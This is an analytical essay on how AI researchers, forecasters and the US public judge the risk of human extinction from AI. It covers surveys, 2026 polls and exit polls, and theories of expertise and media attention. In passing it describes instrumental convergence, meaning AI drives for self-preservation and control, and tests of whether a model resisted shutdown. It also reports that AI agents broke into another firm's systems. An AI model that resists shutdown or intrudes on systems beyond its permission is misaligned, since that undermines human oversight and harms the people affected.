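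Khlaaf's objection is strong against anyone who presents 10% as a measurement. It is weaker against using a rough number to make a decision, because engineers and insurers also have to plan for disasters that have never happened. But they can usually test the parts, and Xing tries to do the same for one route to extinction. One of Hanania's readers thought that a 2% chance and a 17% chance should lead to much the same policy, trying to make the risk hundreds or thousands of times smaller. That makes sense for a government that knows of a policy that would reduce the risk that much. A researcher who has looked for such a policy and found nothing convincing may also put the risk at 17% but continue to work on translation.

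## Do people who know more about AI worry more about extinction?

It depends on what they know. AI experts who are familiar with ideas from AI safety research tend to worry more about catastrophe than experts who aren't. But AI experts as a group are more optimistic about AI than the public is, and in 2022 forecasters with proven records put the odds of extinction far lower than AI specialists did. These comparisons can't show on their own whether learning about AI changed anyone's mind.

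### Experts who know the safety arguments

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 answered. All 111 respondents had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in it for at least a year. Field asked how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

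One of the safety terms was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. They do so because these intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. Many arguments for extinction-level risk depend on this idea. In the survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of the term or knew only the name, while 21% knew it at least fairly well. Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which is too low. The experts surveyed also had gaps in their own field, as 43% knew no more than the name of empirical risk minimisation, a textbook principle of machine learning.

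Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence tended to agree less that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Among people who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% (only three or four people) agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of everyone else.

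A few respondents may account for most of the correlation. The safety researchers in Field's sample came mainly from one fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. Their average answers are all multiples of one seventh, so apparently only seven of them rated the statements. On a scale from 1 to 5, their agreement that the risks are overstated averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If these seven scored 2.5 points above everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, the correlation would be roughly −0.2 even if familiarity made no difference to the others' answers.

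Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" is also a poor measure of knowing the argument. Only 37% of respondents knew even a little about the term, but 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Even more, 77%, agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43% thought that people generally overstate these risks, at least a fifth must have held both views.

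### AI experts compared with the public

In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) compared 5,410 US adults with 1,013 AI experts living in the US. They surveyed both groups between August and October 2024, drawing the experts from authors and presenters at 21 conferences. Along with their results, the table also includes results from the same surveys published in Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*.

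| View | Experts (%) | Public (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 56 | 17 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15 | 51 |
| AI is likely to cause major harm to humans | 20 | 35 |
| AI is unlikely to cause major harm to humans | 46 | 18 |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25 | 56 |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70 | 66 |
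| AI will harm elections | 61 | 50 |
| More worried about too little regulation than too much | 56 | about 60 |

The experts were far more hopeful overall, but they were no less worried than the public about false information, elections or weak regulation. Pew did not ask about extinction. "Major harm to humans" could mean anything from a wave of fatal accidents to the end of humanity, so the 20% and the 35% are only loosely related to extinction risk.

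Pew's experts were also a broader group than the people who build models, because the conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as research. About three-quarters of the experts were men, judging by the averages for each sex, and 63% of the men expected a positive impact, compared with 36% of the women. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall share would have been about 50%, still nearly three times the public's 17%, so the gender balance explains little of the gap. Pew couldn't weight the answers because it had no population figures for AI experts, so the results describe only the people who replied.

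### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared forecasts by subject experts with forecasts by "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions about the near future. It ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before the release of ChatGPT. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics took part. They made forecasts over four stages and earned rewards both for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

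The experts and superforecasters didn't reach the shared estimate that the organisers had hoped would combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' judgement, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts. A machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* page gives the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 as 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, an eightfold difference, and describes very little convergence. The experts' 3% is below the medians of 5% to 10% in the AI Impacts surveys, but those cover permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

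By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers, and the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the scores that language models later achieved on three tests.

| Test | Experts (%) | Superforecasters (%) |
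|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25 | 7.2 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5 | 20.1 |

If the three results were independent, multiplying their probabilities would favour the experts by a factor of about 17. But the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models raised all three scores, so it is safer to treat them as one surprise, which favours the experts by a factor of 2 to 3.5. That is a good reason to prefer the experts' forecasts of the pace of AI progress, but a weaker reason to prefer their 3% estimate of extinction risk, because someone can predict a test score correctly and still be wrong about whether the system that achieves it will kill anyone.

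Not all skilled general forecasters give low odds. In 2022 Samotsvety, a small group with a strong forecasting record, published much higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the tournament's superforecasters did. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guessed that Samotsvety's members had thought about the subject for longer and had more technical expertise, but warned that the two groups had answered questions that are hard to compare.

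### Why knowledge and worry might go together

There is little direct evidence for the simplest explanation, that knowledge causes worry because people who learn the arguments find them convincing. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including part of Aschenbrenner's essay series, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions hardly moved, and no reading had a clearly different effect from the others. But this was a weak test, because each reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached this stage, or about 22 per reading. The tournament gave people months to consider the arguments, and the superforecasters' median estimate was still below 1%. Exposure to the arguments is evidently not enough to make most people very worried.

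A selection effect could produce the same pattern even if learning about AI changed nobody's mind. Imagine 10,000 students, of whom 1,000 are worried about extinction. If 20% of the worried students and 1% of the others go into AI safety, the field gains 200 worried people and 90 others, making it 69% worried. Selection can also make the rest of AI research more optimistic, because people who expect AI to end humanity have a good reason not to work on making it more capable. The optimism of Pew's experts and the worry of Field's safety researchers could both arise because people choose work that suits their beliefs.

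People who build a technology may also grow used to it, or have a stake in it. Pew found that 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Whether experts work for a company seems to matter less. Among those at private companies, 63% predicted a positive impact on the country, compared with 55% of those at universities. That gap of eight points is much smaller than the 39 points between all experts and the public. But professors whose grants and reputations depend on AI also have a stake in it. This explanation fits the heads of the AI companies less well. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned chances of about 10–25% while continuing to build. If having a stake simply made people deny danger, they should have given lower numbers, though a chief executive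 may also gain from describing the product as immensely powerful.

For *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie drew on 140 interviews with missile-guidance engineers, military officers and defence officials. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he argued that the people most certain about a technology are its committed users, such as an officer whose plans depend on the missile, because they see only the finished product. The people who make the knowledge have doubts because they know about the awkward test results and the judgement calls. Outsiders who distrust the institution or favour a rival technology are very uncertain. Confidence therefore does not simply rise the closer people are to the technology. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the laboratory, the committed users are at the bottom of a trough.

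In AI, the committed users might be executives who build products on someone else's model, while the engineers who trained it would have more doubts. Pew's results fit the other side of the trough, where the public is less confident than people in the field. But Pew didn't separate people who train models from people who apply them, so its surveys can't show whether the engineers have more doubts.

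Committed users may become so sure partly because the makers keep their doubts private. In *Wrong, but Useful*, modellers of infectious disease said it is hard to persuade a policymaker to rely on a model while explaining that it is wrong. An AI engineer briefing a minister may feel the same pressure. Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found that makers and users can be hard to tell apart, and that modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting flaws in the models they had built. The distinction is blurred in AI too, since an engineer who prepares training data is a user of her colleagues' work. The trough also describes how certain people are about a technology rather than how much they worry about it. An engineer who loses confidence in her own model might raise her estimate of the chance of extinction from 1% to 5%, or decide that such machines will never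 work well enough to be dangerous.

Following the same people over time would distinguish between these explanations better than another one-time survey. Researchers could ask several thousand machine learning students how worried they are, offer a random half of them a term-long course on AI safety, and survey them all again each year as they take jobs.

| Explanation | What the study would find if it is right |
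|---|---|
| Knowledge causes worry | Students offered the course become more worried than the others and stay that way |
| Selection | Students who later take safety jobs were already more worried at the start |
| Habituation | Worry falls during years of building AI and stays low after people leave |
| A stake in the technology | Worry falls when people join a company and rises once they leave and sell their shares |
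| Certainty trough | People who train models become less sure of them than colleagues who sell or build on them |

Several of these could be true at once. A student might take the course because she is already worried and become more worried by taking it, so a study has to offer the course at random to measure its effect.

### Which experts know about extinction?

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued in 2002 that societies should judge expertise by experience rather than by certificates. They distinguished contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. They cited the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, who had no scientific credentials but knew things about grazing on the fells that government scientists needed and ignored after the Chernobyl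 accident. Collins and Evans also held that technical skill gives no special authority over political questions, such as how much risk a society should accept. Demeritt (2006) used climate change to test their theory against rivals, including Bruno Latour's proposal to abandon the division between science and politics.

On this view, someone who trains models has contributory expertise in training models. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy making a similar point about AI researchers, most of whom specialise in one branch, just as most software developers aren't experts in cybersecurity. Extinction-level risk also involves several kinds of question. In simplified form,

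P(extinction) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*),

where *A* is that people build AI powerful enough to be a threat, *B* is that they lose control of it, and *C* is that the loss of control kills everyone. With made-up values of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the result is 4.8%. Engineers who build models know most about *A*. If they convince everyone that *A* is certain, the total rises only to 6%. Safety researchers have the best claim to know about *B*. For *C*, it would help to ask virologists, military planners and people who have run governments in an emergency. If they cut 0.2 to 0.02, the total falls below 0.5%. No profession covers all three, and putting reliable numbers on any of them is a separate skill, which the tournament tested.

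### How far should outsiders defer to the specialists?

Safety specialists have thought about *B* longer than anyone else, and many of their critics haven't looked at the argument they reject. The specialists in the tournament were also less surprised by AI progress than the superforecasters were. A sceptic can answer that the people who know most about a set of ideas are usually those who already accept it. Astrologers, for example, know more about astrology than astronomers do, but that is no reason to believe in horoscopes. Specialists reply that astronomers can explain what is wrong with astrology, while a critic who has never heard of instrumental convergence can't yet explain what is wrong with the argument for AI risk.

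The main argument against deferring to specialists is that they chose the field because they already thought the risk mattered, and learned from the same few writers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. If the errors of any two people in a group of *n* have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of all their judgements is only as informative as the average of about *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. For 1,000 specialists and a modest correlation of 0.1, that is about ten. Specialists can reply that the same formula applies to optimists who trained in the same laboratories and own shares in the same companies, and that oncologists also chose their field because they thought cancer mattered, but are not trusted less for it. However, survival rates show whether cancer treatments work, and there is no comparable test for judgements about extinction.

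Researchers with great technical skill can still disagree about the danger from AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, while LeCun considers the chance effectively zero. All three helped invent the methods behind today's models, so a difference in technical knowledge can't explain their disagreement. Unfamiliarity with the safety arguments can't explain it either, since LeCun has debated them with Bengio in public. A stake in the industry doesn't clearly explain it, because LeCun spent years as Meta's chief AI scientist and Hinton worked at Google for a decade. They disagree mostly about machines that nobody has built. LeCun expects engineers to reach human-level AI by different methods and to design it to stay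 under control, and the other two doubt that this will happen in time.

Averaging Hinton's and LeCun's estimates doesn't help much, because the result depends on the averaging method and on exactly how low LeCun's estimate is, rather than on anything about neural networks. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts Hinton at about 50% and LeCun at 0%, using a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems. LeCun has also said that his figure is below 1%. If he means 1%, the ordinary average is about 25%, while the geometric mean of their odds, also a standard method, gives 9%. If he means 0.01%, the ordinary average is still about 25%, but the geometric mean gives 1%.

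Outsiders can rely on specialists for narrower matters, such as whether a particular model resisted being switched off in a test, because other researchers can repeat the test. They may also be able to make some decisions without settling the overall probability of extinction. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is enough to justify paying for research with a reasonable chance of reducing the risk, because so many lives are at stake. Stopping the development of frontier models would cost far more, and that decision depends heavily on whether the right number is closer to LeCun's or to Hinton's.

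## How much does the public worry, and how high does it rank the worry?

In September 2026, most Americans told pollsters they were concerned that AI could threaten or destroy humanity. In October, registered voters rated sixteen issues for the coming congressional elections, and AI came eleventh. When Gallup asked people in July to name the country's most important problem in their own words, fewer than one in 200 mentioned advances in computers or technology. These results are consistent, since it is easier to agree that AI is a worry than to rank it above prices, health care or the war with Iran.

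### Polls that ask about extinction directly

Since 2023, the polling company YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI could wipe out humanity. That year 46% of adults were concerned, according to the online discussion *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

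Concern did not climb steadily in between. A survey of 1,110 adults in late November and early December 2024, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, used nearly the same wording and found only 36% concerned. The share was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, whereas the Future of Life Institute's survey had found self-described experts less convinced of the risks. In early 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41% were concerned while 45% were not. The share concerned was similar, at 43%, among people who had worked in the technology industry. Far more respondents worried about technology's effects on misinformation (84%) and privacy (83%).

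The London firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, after senior people at AI companies had publicly warned about the danger. The margin of error was 2.2 points. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. Headlines used the total of 63%, while the first two groups alone make up 37%. A newspaper could therefore report either that most Americans see a risk of the end of humanity or that fewer than four in ten see a serious one. "Moderate" is also hard to interpret, since a person who puts the chance at 2% might reasonably call that low, moderate or intolerable.

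Quinnipiac University got a higher figure with milder wording. It polled 1,202 adults on 24–27 September and published the results on 30 September. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", 73% in total. A person can be somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten survival while thinking it very unlikely to happen.

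Quinnipiac then made people choose which worried them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The 73% therefore doesn't measure how many Americans fear losing control of AI, because someone who expects a terrorist group to design a plague with a chatbot's help would also say that AI threatens human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order in a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use them to harm others.

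Another 73% from the same month measures worry about serious harm to society, not extinction. Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September, and that share worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent such harm, which could mean mass unemployment or a wave of fraud. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* also reports that 69% had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, so most respondents had recently heard the warnings when they answered.

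The evidence is weaker that the warnings changed general opinion of AI. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of respondents who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since March. The September poll had a three-point margin of error, and if August's was similar, a change of less than about four points could be chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

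### Is the worry partisan?

The gap between Democrats and Republicans depends on the question, and it looks smallest when pollsters ask about the destruction of humanity. In the Politico poll, 17% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 and 17% of those who voted for Kamala Harris said "almost certain", according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). More Harris voters than Trump voters called the risk significant (26% compared with 17%). That accounts for most of the gap in the share who saw at least a moderate risk, which Anadolu Agency puts at 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters.

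The parties are further apart on how serious AI's risks are in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll for The Economist on 18–21 September, found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious.

One explanation is that party leaders have started to give their voters cues. Trump had dismissed warnings about existential risk, while Senator Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, had proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. But Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, also called for federal action, and CBS News found that views on AI did not closely follow age or party. Liberals' level of concern has changed, but conservatives' was 45% in 2023 and 44% in 2026, so there is no sign that conservatives have been persuaded to worry less.

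### How high AI ranks among other issues

For *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published on 8 October, Pew Research Center asked registered voters how important each of sixteen issues was to their vote in the midterm congressional elections. AI was very important to 44%, just behind gun policy (45%) and just ahead of the size of the federal government (43%). The economy led with 84%, followed by the future of democracy (73%) and health care (68%). Of voters who preferred Democratic candidates, 54% rated AI very important, compared with 34% of those who preferred Republicans.

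AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, found a lower figure. It surveyed 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, and 35% counted AI among the most important issues in their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living and 64% for the war with Iran. Voters' priorities for the next Congress followed the same order. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* reports that about four in ten wanted new laws on AI to be a high priority. That is half the share who said so about living costs, but more than the three in ten who chose ending military aid to Israel.

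*The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), which Gallup published on 29 October, put the economy, health care and the Iran war at the top of eleven topics. Gallup had telephoned 1,057 registered voters on 1–19 October, and UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections* reports that 50% called the economy extremely important, 50% health care and 47% the war. Climate change came last with 29%. EconoTimes reports that 30% called the construction of data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, extremely important. Voters who worry about superintelligence might not consider data-centre construction important, so this figure might not reflect their concern.

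All these polls asked people about AI directly. Gallup's oldest question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", lists no options, and Gallup then sorts the answers into categories (Gallup, 2026). From January to July 2026, "Advancement of computers/technology" accounted for 1% of answers in April and less than half a per cent in each of the other six months (Gallup, 2026). Gallup's *Most Important Problem* trend page shows that 38% named an economic problem in August.

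The July figure predates the September warnings, so it can't show that AI was still absent from people's answers by the election. Gallup's categories could also hide some concern about AI. A copywriter who says "jobs" because she lost clients to a chatbot would presumably count under unemployment. In 2026, 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

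In a survey of 3,554 adults on 6–12 July, Pew asked another open question, about what voters most wanted to hear congressional candidates discuss. *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms* (Butler, 2026) reports that economic issues, specifically prices and affordability, led the answers. Kauno diena's *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai* puts economic answers at 29% and the next category, ethics in government, at 9%, so AI can't have had more than 9%. But the Lithuanian newspaper also reports that AI regulation was among the leading issues in a September Emerson College poll that had voters choose from a set of issues.

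Congressional aides had not expected AI to matter much to voters. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staff which three issues would be most important to voters in November. Only 6% included AI and data centres, while 93% included the cost of living. Staff from the two parties hardly differed.

### What the exit polls measured

In NBC's exit poll for the US midterms on 3 November, 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a major or crucial factor in their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes "AI data centers" as a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. The two findings may not be independent, because news organisations often share the cost of interviewing voters. For example, NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) explains that one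 SSRS poll of tens of thousands of people served the Associated Press and several other outlets.

The phrase "AI and data centers" groups together at least four kinds of voter: one who blames the data centre outside town for her rising electricity bill, one who has lost work to a chatbot, one who thinks AI may end humanity, and one who wants a data centre built for the tax revenue. All four can truthfully say that AI and data centres were a major factor, and that answer doesn't show which reason they had. Asking about AI alone would exclude the first voter but still not distinguish the second from the third.

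The first kind is probably common. CBS News found big majorities against a new data centre in their own community, and its polling earlier in the year traced the opposition to worries about the environment and resources. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that about 60% of voters told the Associated Press in September that they supported limits on new data centres, and that similar numbers worried about water supplies and electricity prices. Pew found that 61% of voters disliked political leaders who back nearby data centres, while 8% liked such leaders.

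EconoTimes quotes Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, as saying that "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address." People worried about extinction have no obvious local meeting to attend, as they would for a planned building.

Fear of extinction and opposition to data centres are partly linked, since voters who expected AI to do more harm than good were also more likely to oppose a local data centre. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* nonetheless treats them as "two distinct channels of opposition" aimed at the same target. That fits the polls better than using one as a proxy for the other, because 72% of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed a data centre in their community while only 33% worried more about autonomous AI than about human misuse.

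Early evidence from the exit polls suggests that concern about AI in general has lasted. CBS News found that most voters in November thought AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac's figures for March and September were also just over half, so the public's pessimism predates the September warnings and was still there when the campaign ended. These polls don't show whether as many people would still say that AI threatens human survival, and a poll held during a week of alarming headlines is a poor guide to that.

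### Why the figures range from 73% to almost nothing

| Question | Poll in 2026 | Mentions human survival? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Yes | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | Politico/Public First, September | Yes | 63% |
| The same risk is significant or almost certain | Politico/Public First, September | Yes | 37% |
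| "AI and data centers" a major or crucial factor in their vote | NBC exit poll, November | No | 56% |
| AI very important to their vote | Pew Research Center, October | No | 44% |
| New AI laws a high priority for Congress | AP-NORC, October | No | About 40% |
| AI among the most important issues in their vote | AP-NORC, October | No | 35% |
| Data-centre construction extremely important to their vote | Gallup, October | No | 30% |
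| Advances in computers or technology the most important problem (own words) | Gallup, July | No | Under 0.5% |

Part of the spread comes from prompting, as it did in the surveys of AI researchers. People readily say they are "somewhat concerned" about the end of humanity once an interviewer raises it, but when asked an open question, they name what is already on their minds, such as rent and the war.

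Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, a habit called acquiescence. The concern questions don't directly ask for agreement, but their wording implies that there is something to be concerned about. A commenter on the 2023 YouGov result thought its wording was likely to bias the answers, but accepted that YouGov is a reputable pollster and that others make the same mistake. A more neutral version could ask whether AI is likely or unlikely to cause extinction, with equal space for both options.

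Support for pausing AI depends on the options a poll offers. Politico offered two, and 48% agreed that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% preferred it to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% chose slowing down. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. The polls took place within two weeks of one another, so public opinion is unlikely to have changed in between. Presumably, many people who chose a pause in the Politico poll would have chosen a slowdown if it had been an option.

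The largest difference, though, comes from whether people have to choose between issues. Pew let voters rate as many issues "very important" as they liked. Its sixteen percentages add up to 823, so the average voter gave that rating to about eight of the sixteen. Answers to Gallup's open question added up to between 133% and 140%, or fewer than one and a half per person. If Pew's voters had each been allowed one issue and divided their choices in proportion to the ratings, the economy would have got about 10% and AI about 5%. In practice, people who have to choose concentrate on a few issues, which is why economic answers reach 38% in Gallup's open question and many other issues get very few mentions.

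Climate change, like AI, scores much higher when pollsters list issues than when they ask an open question. In Pew's list, 41% of voters called environment and climate policy very important, three points fewer than AI. In Gallup's October list, climate change was one point behind data centres. But in Gallup's open question, the whole category of environment, pollution and climate change never rose above 1% between January and July, which doesn't mean that Americans don't care about the climate. By autumn 2026, voters as a whole rated AI about as important as climate change, which campaigners have worked on for decades, though supporters of Democratic candidates still put climate ahead by 66% to 54%.

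### Has an issue public formed?

An issue can matter in politics even if most voters don't rank it first. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that most citizens have no settled opinion on most issues, and that each issue has its own "issue public", the minority who follow it closely and act on it. Gun owners who vote only on gun rights are an example. A candidate may lose far more by angering 5% of voters who will vote, donate and canvass against her over a policy than by disappointing 60% who mildly favour it.

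A group of voters who care strongly about data centres may be forming. Pew found that 43% of voters dislike leaders "a lot" for supporting local data centres, rising to 58% among those who backed Democratic candidates. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, both made data centres central to their campaigns.

But CBS News also found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. If the issue had decided their votes, more of them should have voted for Democrats, at least where the Democrat campaigned against data centres and the Republican did not. CBS News (2026) attributed the overall result mainly to the economy and voters' rejection of Trump's policies. It is therefore easier to show that the opposition is strong than that it affected votes.

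For extinction risk, the evidence is much thinner. None of the September figures measures whether people have written to a representative, given money or changed their vote. If the 17% who told Politico that the destruction of humanity was almost certain behaved as though they believed it, they would outnumber the voters many single-issue campaigns can hope to win, and AI should have featured prominently in answers to open questions about the country's problems. Presumably more of them were expressing a mood or choosing the strongest answer available than stating a forecast that guides their lives.

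A smaller group could exist without showing up in national polls. Half a per cent of US adults is more than a million people, over a thousand times McAleese's count of the AI safety workforce, but a poll of 1,000 adults would include only about five of them. Membership lists, donations and turnout at protests would be better evidence of such a group than another national poll.

Climate change suggests that worry does not turn into votes by itself. Another participant in the 2023 discussion of YouGov's question pointed to a survey in which over half of young people thought climate change had doomed humanity, and noted that Europe's green parties had seen no huge surge in support.

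People may also hold an opinion that has little effect on their votes until an event makes the issue urgent. In a conversation published by The Argument, a political magazine, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI matter more to the public. A colleague gave the example of abortion. Polls before 2022 had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they gave little sign of how much it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court did so. If AI follows this pattern, the rankings are the better guide to how people vote until a disaster happens, and the 73% roughly measures how many might listen afterward.

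### Evidence from outside the United States

Nearly all of these polls are American. British opinion has moved in the same direction, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed a week of warnings in September 2026. "Impact" covers jobs and misinformation as well as survival, so the British poll is closer in subject to the Reuters/Ipsos poll than to Quinnipiac's.

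A much broader but older comparison of how people rank problems comes from Gallup, which between March and October 2025 asked about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each of 107 countries to name their country's most important problem. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that the United States was one of only nine countries where politics came first. AP's *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026) reports that about a third of Americans named politics, and that the share was clearly higher only in Taiwan, which faces the threat of a Chinese invasion.

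On average, 23% of adults across the 107 countries named the economy as their main concern, more than twice the share for work, politics or security, which came next, according to Newsbomb's *Gallup*. The coverage does not list AI among the leading answers, but a global average could hide a country where it mattered more, and Gallup finished its interviews before the events of 2026. The survey suggests that AI is least likely to rank first in low-income countries, where 38% of people named economic problems, including food and shelter, as their main concern, compared with 21% in high-income countries. Someone who is unsure of having enough to eat may be as willing as an American to tell a pollster that AI could destroy humanity, but has more reason to name another problem first.

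## How did extinction risk get into the news?

Extinction risk from AI has become major news twice. In the spring of 2023, the news came from short public statements with famous signatories. In September 2026, it came from people inside the AI companies, eight weeks after AI agents had broken into another firm's systems. Reporters could have covered the same warning at any time in between, but it got much less attention, so its content alone can't explain when it became news. Three theories of public attention, all older than the web, explain part of the pattern.

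### What the press tells people to think about

The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972) tested this idea on the 1968 presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying. They also counted the stories on each issue in the nine newspapers, magazines and television networks that supplied nearly all the town's political news. The emphasis voters gave each issue and the emphasis it got in major stories had a correlation of 0.967, close to the maximum of 1.

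McCombs and Shaw warned that this didn't prove their theory. Newspapers might follow their readers, although that was unlikely in Chapel Hill, because five of the nine outlets were national and the other four were from outside the town. Editors and voters might also both have been reacting to the Vietnam War and to crime, which is harder to rule out. Their tables also list only five main issues, and a close match is easier to get with so few.

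*Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) reports that researchers first studied which issues the news emphasises, and later also studied which aspects of those issues it emphasises. This matters for AI because someone who reads every day about its effect on jobs or electricity bills may come to consider it important without ever thinking about extinction.

### Why a warning has to keep changing

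*The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) treats public attention as a scarce resource. Problems compete for it in "public arenas" such as the news media, legislatures and charitable foundations, each of which has a limited "carrying capacity". *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* gives newspaper columns and television airtime as examples of these limits. Legislatures also have limited days for hearings, and charities have limited money. If a television bulletin has room for twelve stories, a thirteenth, however serious, gets in only by displacing another.

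The arenas also affect one another. Legislators hold hearings on what they read in the papers, and reporters then cover the hearings, so a problem that gets into one arena is more likely to get into another. But it needs sustained drama to stay in an arena, and a warning loses drama when people have heard it before. Hudson's *Celebrity status* quotes a later summary of Hilgartner and Bosk's ranking of problems, which puts a few "celebrity" problems at the top, problems that professionals and activists keep alive in the middle, and most problems on the margins. Extinction risk from AI was in the middle group for years, and each time it rose, the people warning about it had added something new.

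### The two statements of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, had signed by the time most newspapers reported it a week later, and the total eventually passed 30,000. Some early signatures were fake, including Yann LeCun's, but this did little to stop the coverage, probably because reporters cared more about a few famous names and a demand that companies would have to accept or refuse.

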